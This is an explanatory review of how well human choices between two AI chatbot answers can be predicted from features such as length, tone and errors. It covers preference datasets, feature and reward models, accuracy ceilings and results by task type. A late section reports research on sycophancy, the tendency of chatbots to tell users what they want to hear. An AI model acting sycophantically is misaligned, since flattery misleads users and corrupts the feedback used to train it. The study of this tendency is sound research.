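# How well human preferences between AI answers can be predicted, by type of task

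## Preference pairs, features and types of task

Much of what developers know about the quality of AI chatbots comes from asking people to read two answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, on these choices, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. Researchers also try to predict the choices from properties of the answers that they can name and measure, such as length, layout, tone and the number of mistakes. They want to know how well this works, whether it works better for some kinds of request than for others, and what explains the choices they fail to predict.

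A person might be asked to choose between two AI answers to the question "What is 17 × 24?" One gives 408, with a line of working. The other lays out its steps under headings, but adds 340 and 68 incorrectly and gets 398. Predicting the person's choice is easier if we know which answer is right, how likely the person is to check, and how much a tidy layout counts in an answer's favour.

A request for a short story about two brothers selling their late father's van has no single correct answer. Suppose one story runs to 200 words and ends with the brothers counting the money in silence, while the other is three times as long and ends with a reconciliation. Length and tone may help predict which one a person will prefer, and so may knowing whether that person likes sentimental endings. A prediction based on all of this could still be wrong, because the choice may depend on a sentence in the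 middle that one reader finds moving and another skims past.

### Collecting the choices

Each data point in this research is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. The labels come from paid annotators, users of comparison websites, or upvotes.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid crowdworkers to chat with models built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

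Comparison sites rely on volunteers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a free website where visitors type any prompt and read answers from two anonymous chatbots. Visitors then choose one of four buttons, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026): A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site, since renamed Arena, reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. Other sites have applied the format to code completion and scientific questions, according to *DSArena* (2026), which applies it to whole data-science reports.

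Stanford's Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit upvotes. It takes posts that contain a question or an instruction, pairs two comments on the same post, and treats the one that readers upvoted more as preferred. The readers were voting on comments as they read a thread, and nobody asked them to compare the two.

People's choices between AI answers affect how chatbots are trained and ranked. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict their crowdworkers' choices, then used its scores as the reward in further training to push the chatbot towards replies that scored well. Anything that sways the crowdworkers, whether or not it is a good reason to prefer a reply, can therefore influence the chatbot. Votes on comparison sites determine a chatbot's public rank and can also be used in training. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with model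 developers.

Two of the five datasets that recur in the research were designed to capture differences between people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, steered many participants towards values and controversial subjects. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that chatbots' answers to the same prompt tend to express much the same values, so they prompted a model to write answers that differ.

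| Dataset | Who chooses | What they compare | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | Answers from two anonymous chatbots to the visitor's own prompt | About 240,000 votes by January 2024; over 82 million, of all kinds, by June 2026 | Chiang and colleagues; Arena |
| HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") | Crowdworkers | Two replies at each turn of a chat | 169,352 comparisons | Bai and colleagues; count from Zhang and colleagues |
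| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries | Up to four answers, which they rate on a sliding scale | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Four answers, most of them written to differ in values | 233,319 comparisons, 44% with a written explanation | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reddit upvotes | Forum readers | Two comments on one post | 385,000 pairs | Stanford |

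Most studies discard close calls, so the pairs they use are not a representative sample of all choices. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison where the worker reported only the weakest degree of preference. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) kept a Reddit pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. From PRISM, they used only pairs of the best-rated and worst-rated answers. The discarded pairs would be hard for anyone to predict, so success rates on the remaining pairs probably overstate how well a predictor would do on all choices.

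How a dataset's makers produce the answers also matters, because a choice can reveal a preference only where the two answers differ. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told their chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer, to stop length from driving the ratings. The dataset can therefore reveal little about how much people like long answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user. Some people would want a reply that appeals to their faith and others a secular one, but if the chatbot offers two secular replies, the choice between them doesn't show that difference.

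### The feature model

The basic tool for explaining choices is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers, called a feature model from here on:

P(A preferred) = σ( Σ wᵢ · (feature i of A − feature i of B) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each feature is a number that describes an answer, such as its word count or its number of errors. The model takes the difference between A and B on each feature, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results. The function σ converts the sum into the probability that a person prefers A. A sum of zero gives 50%. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the sum, so the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to 100%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for choices people have already made.

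Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, fitted a model of this form to votes from Chatbot Arena. They used 29 features, each coded +1 if answer A does better on it, −1 if it does worse and 0 if the two are equal. In one pair, a user asks for an itinerary for a Saturday in Paris from noon to ten in the evening, with lunch and dinner, preferably vegan, and no museums. The user chose answer A, which is 102 words long. Answer B is 346 words long, includes a museum and wrongly describes a place as a vegan bakery. Under their coding rules, A scores +1 on eight features, including clarity and all three counts of errors, −1 on length and richness of information, and 0 on the other nineteen.

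As an invented example of how weights become a probability, suppose that greater length has a weight of 0.3, fewer severe errors a weight of 0.5, and everything else a weight of zero. Answer A is shorter and has fewer severe errors, so its sum is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the model gives it a chance of winning of σ(0.2), or about 55%. If the two itineraries were equally long, the sum would be 0.5 and the chance 62%. Li and colleagues report their weights this way, as the chance that an answer wins when it is better on one feature and equal on all the others.

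The number of percentage points a weight adds depends on the answer's starting chance of being preferred. A weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which raises a 50% chance to 62% but an 88% chance only to 92%.

This simple model adds up the features independently, so it cannot represent a case where headings help a long answer and hurt a short one, unless somebody adds that combination as a feature. The prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels out in the subtraction. A joke therefore gets the same weight whether the user asked for a limerick or for help with a tax return, which is one reason to fit a separate model for each type of request, as Li and colleagues did. A weight also describes only an association, and Movva and colleagues warn that the features they find may not cause the choices. Long answers, for example, may win because of what the extra words contain.

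### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a language model that has learned from preference pairs to read an answer and give it a single score, without using a list of features. Bai and colleagues turn two scores into a probability with the same curve as above, 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the score of A minus the score of B. A feature model calculates Δ as a sum whose terms anyone can inspect, whereas a reward model's scores come from a network with up to billions of parameters, which can respond to anything in the text, including qualities that no researcher has thought of. Movva and colleagues write that reward models can predict choices accurately but give no insight into why people make them. The two models are useful together because if a reward model predicts choices that a feature model misses, the text contains predictive information that the listed features don't capture.

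(Leaderboards use the curve as well. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Chiang and colleagues use to rank chatbots, each chatbot has one strength, and the difference between two strengths gives the chance that one beats the other. Nothing about the particular answers enters the calculation, although Arena can extend the model with features of style.)

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a researcher asks which answer is better. It needs no training on preference pairs, so its choices depend on its earlier training and may differ from people's. Many judges also favour the first answer, or the second, regardless of content. Li and colleagues dealt with this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results.

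Researchers also use LLM judges to measure the features. Software can count words, but rating how friendly an answer is takes judgment, so Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo rate most features from 0 to 3 and list the errors. Four of the researchers checked 50 annotated pairs and agreed with 93% of the ratings for general properties and 85% of the errors listed. Many "accuracy" features are therefore based on one model's fallible judgment of accuracy. The judge's mistakes usually pull a feature's weight towards zero, so a small weight on errors could mean that people care little about them or that the judge often misjudged them.

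### Style, accuracy and the features in between

A stylistic feature measures how an answer is presented, such as its length, use of bullet points, politeness, humour or confident tone. An accuracy feature measures whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues count four types of error (false statements, contradictions of the user's request, wrong arithmetic and faulty code) and classify them as minor, moderate or severe. The distinction between style and accuracy matters because the better-looking answer can be wrong, as it is in the sum above.

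Some features are hard to sort. Clarity can reflect both style and correctness. Li and colleagues define a clear answer as one that is easy to read and unambiguous, but an explanation is often muddled because its writer got something wrong, and a proof may be hard to follow because it has a gap. Relevance concerns content but not truth. Li and colleagues told their judge to ignore inaccuracies when rating relevance and richness of information, so a detailed falsehood still counts as rich. They then counted a difference in relevance only when one answer was wholly irrelevant and the other was not. In the Paris pair, the judge rated A's relevance 3 and B's 1, but the model still received a zero for relevance.

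Following instructions also falls between the two kinds. The museum visit in answer B counts as an error because it contradicts the request, and it also lowers B's score on a separate feature for satisfying the user's constraints. When two features record the same flaw, the regression splits its effect between them, and the split can be close to arbitrary. A feature model may therefore predict well even though its individual weights are unreliable.

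### Objective and open-ended tasks

An objective task has an answer that can be checked against a standard, while an open-ended task has many acceptable answers. Researchers often treat these as two separate categories. For example, Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from their data before they began, but kept the doubtful cases. Kirk and colleagues instead describe a spectrum, with a question about the capital of France near one end and a question about whether abortion is wrong near the other.

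Tasks are better placed on a spectrum from those with checkable answers to those judged by taste, since many involve both. Tests can show whether code runs, but not whether a colleague will find it pleasant to maintain. Advice on a weekend in Paris is mostly a matter of taste, but it can include checkable facts, such as whether a restaurant serves vegan food. A story can also be checked against a word limit if the request sets one. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classes mathematics and software among the creative fields, on the grounds that people ultimately decide which code to adopt and which work wins prizes.

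Even when a task's answers can be checked for accuracy, checking may not help predict which answer in a given pair people will prefer. If both answers to a sum are 408, the difference in the accuracy feature is zero, and the choice rests on the same sort of qualities as a choice between two stories. Such pairs become more common as chatbots get more of these questions right. A dataset labelled "mathematics" may therefore contain few choices that depended on correctness.

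### Four explanations for a missed choice

Suppose a feature model gives the longer story about the van a 70% chance of being preferred, and the reader picks the short one. A single miss is unremarkable, since a 70% chance implies three misses in ten. When misses remain common across thousands of pairs, there are four possible explanations.

A choice that the listed features don't explain may be noise, because the reader was tired or nearly indifferent and might choose differently tomorrow. It may reflect disagreement between readers who each choose consistently, with some liking reconciliations and others finding them contrived. The list may be missing a dimension, such as believable dialogue, that readers respond to and could name. Or the choice may reflect an inarticulable preference, which readers share and a model can learn from enough examples, although no stated criterion captures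 it.

Noise and disagreement limit any predictor that has no information about who is choosing. A predictor can also fail because its list of dimensions is incomplete, which a longer list would fix. Spangher and colleagues make a similar division in their model of preference. They separate what a program can check, what a written criterion can describe, and what only a model trained on the texts and choices themselves picks up, and they combine noise and personal taste in one leftover term. Separating noise from taste requires several people to judge the same pair, or one person to judge it twice, and most preference datasets contain neither. Community Alignment is an exception, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

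## How predictability is measured and where its ceiling lies

The measured predictability of people's choices depends partly on how researchers score the predictions and partly on how much people agree with each other. A feature model that picks the preferred answer 65% of the time may be close to the highest achievable accuracy on one set of answer pairs and far below it on another.

### Four scores

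Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs not used to fit a model for which the model picks the preferred answer. Random guessing would score 50%. Researchers hold pairs back because a flexible model can memorise random patterns in the data, which makes it more accurate on the pairs it was fitted to than on new ones. The split should also keep all answers to one prompt on the same side, as Spangher and colleagues did, so that the model is tested only on new prompts.

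Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a prediction was. If a model gives the longer of two stories about a van a 51% chance of being preferred, and the reader prefers it, the model gets the same score as if it had given 99%.

Unlike accuracy, AUC takes confidence into account. For preference pairs, it is the chance that the model gives answer A a higher probability in a randomly drawn pair that A won than in one that A lost. A model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 100% in half of the pairs and 50% in the rest has an accuracy of 75%, because it guesses correctly on half of the uncertain pairs. Its AUC is 0.875, because it has to guess only when both of the drawn pairs are uncertain. A model that is right 75% of the time with the same confidence throughout has an AUC of 0.75. So an AUC of 0.67 doesn't mean that a model picks the right answer 67% of the time.

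AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether they match actual frequencies. A model whose probabilities are all much too extreme can have the same AUC as one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.

Log loss tests the probabilities themselves. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a model that gives 50% every time has an average penalty of exactly 1 bit. A prediction of 99% costs about 0.01 bits when it is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong, so a few overconfident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions. A pseudo-R² expresses log loss as an improvement on a model with no features:

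pseudo-R² = 1 − (log loss of the model) / (log loss with no features)

Pseudo-R² values look small. A model that assigns a 60% probability to one answer in every pair, and is right 60% of the time, has a pseudo-R² of 0.03. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, the best possible predictor reaches only 0.12.

The explained share compares a feature model with something better:

explained share = (feature model's score − chance) / (reference score − chance)

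The reference is either a stronger model, such as a reward model, or the ceiling. Economists use the same ratio, with errors in place of scores, to judge theories of human behaviour, and call it completeness. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) applied it to problems such as predicting the sure payment that people value as much as a given lottery. When many people have valued the same lottery, a table of the best prediction for each lottery shows the lowest error any theory could achieve. Most preference pairs occur only once, so researchers can't build such a table for them. Instead, they usually treat a flexible machine-learning model as the best possible predictor, as Liang (2025) describes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*.

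The explained share can change a great deal with the choice of reference. *DEAR* (Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 votes on each pair of edited versions of the same photograph. A regression on editing settings and simple image measurements predicted the majority's choice 76% of the time. The best neural networks reached 81%, and the researchers estimated the ceiling at about 90%. The regression's explained share is 84% if the networks are the reference, but only 66% if the ceiling is. Movva and colleagues likewise report 67% or 84% for the same features, depending on which model is the reference.

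A weak reference makes the feature model look better than it is. Movva and colleagues checked for this by training a larger reward model on their biggest dataset, where it scored 68.7%, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one. A reference can also be too strong if it uses clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues tested for such clues and corrected for the ones they found.

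The explained share also depends on which score is used to calculate it. If a feature model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, the explained share is one half on accuracy but only about one quarter on log loss, assuming that every pair is equally uncertain. Spangher and colleagues calculated their shares from both AUC and log loss, and the tasks came out in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the ranking of tasks is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

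The explained share is also a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain over chance. Explaining one point of a two-point gain gives 50%, as does explaining fifteen points of a thirty-point gain. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so an explained share of a two-point gain is close to meaningless. Tasks that are about equally predictable can have very different explained shares. Among eleven tasks that Spangher and colleagues' strongest models predicted about equally well, the share that stated criteria could explain ranged from 56% to 100%.

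### Choices that raise the score

Researchers can raise a model's score without improving the model by dropping ties. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday prompts, of which 21% were ties, after excluding cases where the visitor judged both answers bad. With that share of ties, a model that picks the winner in 65% of the decided pairs would score 62% if each tie counted as a coin flip. Voting on Arena is also voluntary, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes, so visitors who see little difference may leave without voting.

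Keeping only decisive pairs can greatly raise a model's score. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated designs. The panels were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36% and split 3–2 on 47%. A model that matched the majority on every unanimous and 4–1 pair, and guessed at random on the 3–2 splits, would score about 77%. Without the 3–2 splits, the same model would score 100%. Discarding close pairs also raises the ceiling, so a score on filtered pairs should be compared with a ceiling calculated from the same pairs.

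Scores also rise when researchers tune a model on the test pairs. They usually try several feature sets and settings, and Liang explains that they should compare these on separate validation pairs and save the test pairs for the final evaluation. Suppose they instead compare 20 versions on the same 500 test pairs and report the best score. If each version would be right 60% of the time on new pairs and the versions err independently, the best score will be about 64% by luck. Similar versions tend to err together, which makes the gain smaller.

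### The best possible accuracy

Suppose that on a given pair a share p of raters prefers answer A. A predictor that doesn't know which rater is choosing does best by always picking the more popular answer, and is then right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling on accuracy is the average of this over all pairs, which the letter E denotes:

C = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

The rate at which raters agree is easier to measure, and people often take it for the ceiling. Two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree at the rate

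a = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

To see how C and a are related, let d = |2p − 1| be the majority's lead, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Then

C = ½ + ½E[d] and a = ½ + ½E[d²]

Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so a can't exceed C. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so E[d] is at most √E[d²], which equals √(2a − 1). Putting the two together gives

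a ≤ C ≤ ½(1 + √(2a − 1))

When two raters agree 70% of the time, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is between 70% and about 82%, depending on how their disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. The ceiling is 70% if raters are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, because no predictor can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs. It is about 82% if raters split about 82 to 18 on every pair, because a predictor can always pick the more popular answer. A single rater would predict less accurately than this, because the rater is in the minority about 18% of the time.

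| Two raters agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, contrary to common belief. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1960s. *On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) discusses the result, which is that someone who predicts an outcome by copying a single earlier observation makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible predictor. If raters agree 70% of the time, copying one other rater gives 30% errors, so the best predictor must make at least 15% errors and can be right at most 85% of the time. The 82% limit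 is tighter because it takes into account that there are only two answers to choose from.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

The ceiling can't be observed directly, and the obvious estimate of it, the average share of votes that went to the more popular answer, is too high. If five raters all choose at random, the more popular answer still gets 69% of the votes on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this method never understates the ceiling on average. The overestimate shrinks with more votes per item and is largest for items that split people almost evenly.

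The larger side of the designers' votes averages 74%, which Zhu and colleagues use as a ceiling. (They give 62.5% as the average for random raters, but that is the chance of a 3–2 split, and the correct average is 68.75%.) The rate of agreement doesn't have the same bias. The vote splits imply that two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs, so the inequality limits the accuracy of predicting a single designer's choice to just under 70%, rather than 74%.

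The ceiling also depends on whether the model has to predict one person's choice or the majority choice of a panel. If every pair splits the population 70 to 30, the best possible accuracy is 70% for one rater, 84% for the majority of a panel of five and 98% for the majority of a panel of 25, because larger panels are more likely to agree with the majority of the population. The ceiling of about 90% for the edited photographs is for majorities of up to 25 voters, so it doesn't show how well a model could predict single votes on Arena.

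When each item has only a few votes, different methods of estimating the ceiling can lead to opposite conclusions. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined texts that had each been labelled with emotions by about three people. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%. Across the estimates Inoshita compared, unavoidable error made up 38% to 103% of one model's errors, and the top figure would mean that the model had beaten the ceiling. Inoshita's remedy is to divide each item's raters into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the model, so that the same chance votes don't affect both numbers.

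A score above the estimated ceiling may mean that the model trained on the test data, as Ushio and colleagues point out. The ceiling may also be wrong because the repeated labels were collected under different conditions. In their example, people relabelled shrunken photographs and were less sure what the images showed, so the estimated lowest possible error came out higher than the error of an existing model.

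### Knowing who is choosing

The ceiling C applies to predictors that have no information about the rater. Suppose half of all raters always prefer the shorter story and the other half always prefer the longer one. Every pair of stories splits raters evenly, so C is 50%, but a predictor that knew each rater's taste could be right every time. Real gains from information about raters have been smaller. Movva and colleagues raised AUC by up to 1.1% when they gave each rater a personal weight on one feature, the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists.

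Learning one person's preferences also takes many of that person's choices. Plohotnuk and colleagues had 7,678 votes from their most active voter, but their regression predicted those votes only 71% of the time, compared with 76% for majority votes. They had less data to fit the regression to one voter, and one person's votes are likely to be noisier than a panel's majority.

Even a predictor with complete information about a person's taste would miss some choices, because people are inconsistent. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed language research and found that studies very rarely report how consistent each annotator is. The inequality also applies to a person's repeated choices. If people make the same choice again 80% of the time, and judge the pair afresh rather than remember their first answer, the ceiling for such a predictor lies between 80% and 89%.

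### Comparing types of task

The same accuracy can be a good result on one type of task and a poor one on another, because ceilings differ. Chance levels can differ too. Jia and colleagues report that one reward model scored 59% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that prioritizes correctness, and 62% on pairs from the subjective Arena prompts. Guessing scores about 25% on RewardBench 2, where most items require picking the best of four answers, and 50% on the Arena pairs. The model therefore covered 45% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on RewardBench 2, but only 25% on the Arena pairs.

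Accuracy can also differ between subjects because the mix of pairs differs. Suppose that in 60% of mathematics pairs exactly one answer is right, and raters pick it 90% of the time. A feature model that includes correctness predicts 90% of those choices. In the other 40% of pairs, the answers are equally correct, and the model predicts 60% of the choices from style. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. In writing, the model predicts every choice from style and scores 60%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of pairs, since raters respond to style the same way in both subjects. If chatbots improved until only 20% of mathematics pairs had exactly one right answer, the model's accuracy there would fall to 66%, even though raters would be judging as before.

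Dividing by the ceiling doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the ceiling is 90% for pairs with one right answer and 70% for pairs that depend on style. The overall ceiling is then 82% for mathematics and 70% for writing, and the explained shares are 88% and 50%. But on the pairs that depend on style, the explained share is 50% in both subjects.

A fair comparison between types of task needs four things:

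- The same features, measured about equally well. If an LLM judge spots wrong sums more reliably than wooden dialogue, mathematics will look more predictable for that reason alone.
- Matched quality gaps. Researchers can compare only pairs in which the two answers are equally correct, or pairs that independent graders place equally far apart in quality.
- Repeated labels. Several people should judge each pair, and some of them should judge it twice. Whether the model has to predict one person's choice or a majority's, the target should be the same for every type of task.
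- A separate ceiling for each type of task, which researchers calculate after any filtering and from votes that they don't also use to score the model.

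## Regressions on features chosen by researchers

To find out what people's choices depend on, researchers can list the features that might matter, measure them in both answers and fit a feature model. Li and colleagues built on earlier regressions of this kind, fitting a separate model to Chatbot Arena votes for each type of request. Their results show which features are associated with winning on exam questions, code or stories, but not which type of request has the most predictable votes, because the published accuracy is an average over all types.

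### Eleven groups of requests

Li and colleagues took a public collection of Arena conversations and removed ties, votes that both answers were bad, and conversations with more than one turn. They put 400 pairs with unsafe requests in a separate group and used a classifier to sort the rest into ten scenarios, such as exam questions, code, creative writing and advice. To keep common types of request from dominating the sample, they drew 820 pairs from each of the two largest scenarios, knowledge questions and a catch-all category, and 400 from each of the other eight. The final sample had 5,240 pairs in eleven groups.

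Twenty-one of the 29 properties, such as length, clarity, friendliness and willingness to admit limits, can describe any answer. Five apply only to some requests. For example, an answer can support the user's opinion only if the user has expressed one, which happened in 388 pairs. The last three are the error counts.

GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers in the same prompt to keep the standard consistent. For most of the general properties, the researchers hid the user's request because they found that showing it interfered with the ratings. For errors, they gave GPT-4-Turbo a reference answer it had generated separately, and they excluded cases it flagged as ones it couldn't judge reliably. They counted two answers as different in length only if the shorter had less than 70% of the longer one's word count.

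The model is a Bayesian logistic regression, which starts from a prior belief about the weights and updates it using the votes. The prior here is a Laplace distribution centred on zero:

p(wᵢ) ∝ exp(−|wᵢ| / 0.1)

Under this prior, the average size of a weight is 0.1, enough to move a 50% chance to 52.5%. The prior keeps weights close to zero unless the votes support larger ones, which helps when a model estimates 29 weights from about 400 pairs. The researchers divided each group of pairs into ten parts, fitted the model ten times, each time on nine of the parts, and averaged the weights.

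They also collected choices from 32 language models on the same pairs and fitted the same kind of regression to each model's choices. The table lists the properties with the largest positive weights for people and for GPT-4-Turbo in six of the groups.

| Type of request | Strongest properties for people | Strongest properties for GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Fewer severe errors, step-by-step solution, authoritative tone | Fewer severe errors, authoritative tone, step-by-step solution |
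| Code | Novelty, rich information, length | Fewer severe errors, good formatting, novelty |
| Knowledge questions | Fewer severe errors, length, relevance | Fewer severe errors, clarity, fewer moderate errors |
| Advice | Rich information, length, good formatting | Fewer severe errors, clarity, rich information |
| Communication (chitchat and value judgments) | Length, friendliness, fewer severe errors | Fewer severe errors, rich information, fewer moderate errors |
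| Creative writing | Novelty, fewer severe errors, satisfying the user's constraints | Novelty, fewer severe errors, satisfying the user's constraints |

Exam questions and code are the two types of request whose answers are easiest to check. Having fewer severe errors is the strongest predictor of people's choices on exam questions. On code, it isn't among the top three predictors for people, although it ranks first for GPT-4-Turbo. Errors also matter in creative writing, partly because a story that contradicts the request counts as containing an error. Having fewer severe errors is among the top three predictors in eight of the eleven groups for people and in all eleven for GPT-4-Turbo.

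The exact order of the properties is uncertain. If the two answers differ on a property in 200 of 400 pairs, its weight has a standard error of about 0.14, or 3.5 percentage points, before the prior shrinks it. Another sample of votes on code might well put severe errors back in the top three.

### Sensitivity to errors

Averaged over the groups, the chance of a person choosing the answer with fewer severe errors, when the two are otherwise equal, is 62.86%. The chance of GPT-4-Turbo choosing it is 76.19%. For moderate errors, the chances are 52.45% and 58.00%. Minor errors make almost no difference, at 49.01% and 50.11%.

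This comparison probably exaggerates people's tolerance of errors, because GPT-4-Turbo both counted the errors and chose between the answers. When it wrongly flags an error in an answer, it is also likely to choose the other one. Such mistakes strengthen the link between the counted errors and its own choices, but weaken the link with people's choices. Researchers who checked its work agreed with its full list of errors for only 75 of 100 answers. Among the other 31 language models, the highest figure for severe errors was 65.27%, much closer to the figure for people than to GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the most capable models in the study, so some of its extra sensitivity may be real. Experiments in which researchers insert the errors themselves avoid this problem.

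People's dislikes vary less across types of request than their likes do. Admitting a limitation is among the three least preferred properties in nine of the eleven groups. *DecipherPref*, which analyses human judgments released by OpenAI, found a similar pattern with a different list of factors. The most favoured factors varied across tasks, but people consistently disliked outputs that were too brief, went off topic or contained invented facts.

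Li and colleagues also changed the properties of answers directly, which tests cause better than a regression does. They instructed four chatbots to write answers with either the three most preferred or the three least preferred properties for each type of request. Two of the researchers then compared these answers with reference answers to 80 requests. Asking for the least preferred properties cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate from 23.75% to 3.75% and GPT-4-Turbo's from 50% to 35%. Asking for the most preferred properties never raised a win rate by more than 3.75 points, which is within chance for 80 requests. The chatbots may already have been doing most of what people like, leaving less room to improve than to get worse.

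### How far to trust the 78%

The accuracy of a feature model depends on who is choosing as well as on the features. On average over the groups, the regressions predicted 78.12% of people's choices and 86.79% of GPT-4-Turbo's. The human votes came from many visitors, who may disagree with each other, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was a single judge whose choices the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo had also rated most of the properties, so the features already contained its opinions. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the list of properties leaves out more of what people care about. The regression predicted only 63.16% of the choices of LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that may not have had consistent preferences.

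There are also reasons to expect accuracy below 78% on new votes. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the regressions on held-out pairs. If they fitted and scored on the same pairs, overfitting 29 weights to 400 pairs could have raised the accuracy by a few points. If they scored on the held-out tenths, they had already used those tenths to choose the scale of the prior, which would be a milder problem because it tunes only one number.

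The choice of pairs also made preferences easier to predict. Leaving out ties removed many of the votes that would be hardest to predict. The answers came from 2023 chatbots and contained an average of 0.59 severe errors each, so many pairs probably differed in a way that is easy to detect.

The main gap for comparing types of task is that Li and colleagues report no accuracy by scenario, either in the paper or in the README of their public repository. Anyone could calculate it from the annotated pairs and fitting code in that repository. An accuracy calculated from 400 pairs would have a standard error of about two points, so two types of request would have to differ by about six points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

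The weights can't replace the missing accuracies, because a large weight on severe errors helps prediction only when one answer has more of them than the other. Preferences could still be predictable for a type of request with modest weights if its answers usually differ in many properties. The regressions also leave out interactions between properties, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Features and reward models on HH-RLHF

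A feature model's accuracy means more when it can be compared with a reward model's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide this comparison in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and whether people prefer sycophantic replies. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 24 questions, including which reply was more truthful, which was funnier and which agreed better with the user's stated beliefs.

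A Bayesian logistic regression on GPT-4's answers, the kind Li and colleagues later used, picked the preferred reply in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on the same dataset scored about 72%. Taken at face value, these figures give the features an explained share of 97%, meaning the regression achieved 97% of the reward model's gain over chance.

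The held-out set had 1,000 pairs, so the 71.3% has a standard error of 1.4 points. That sampling error alone would allow an explained share of anywhere from 84% to 110%. Sharma and colleagues also used held-out accuracy to choose the scale of their prior. The reward model's score comes from the earlier paper, so it may not have been measured on the same test pairs.

The features also depend on GPT-4's judgment, since it had to read the conversation and assess the replies to decide which was more truthful, relevant or better written. A regression on two dozen such judgments resembles an LLM judge that compares the replies on each quality separately. The result is good evidence that qualities people can name account for most of what this reward model could predict when a capable language model measures them, but not that simpler features, such as counts of words and bullet points, would predict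 as much.

Being better on a single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by about six points at most, but advantages on several features add up. A feature that raises the chance from 50% to 56% has a weight of 0.24, so a reply that is ahead on five such features has a chance of σ(5 × 0.24) = σ(1.2), or 77%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs remained among the strongest features when the researchers refitted the model on different parts of the data or left out other features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some of these checks. Truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour. The study gives only one accuracy figure for all its pairs, so it can't show whether the regression worked better on factual questions than on requests for advice.

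*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a feature model. A language model rates each answer on 13 qualities, including readability, factuality and relevance, and a logistic regression combines the ratings with the answer's length. One of the 13 qualities is helpfulness. On a dataset where people chose the more helpful answer, asking the language model to rate helpfulness is close to asking it which answer people preferred.

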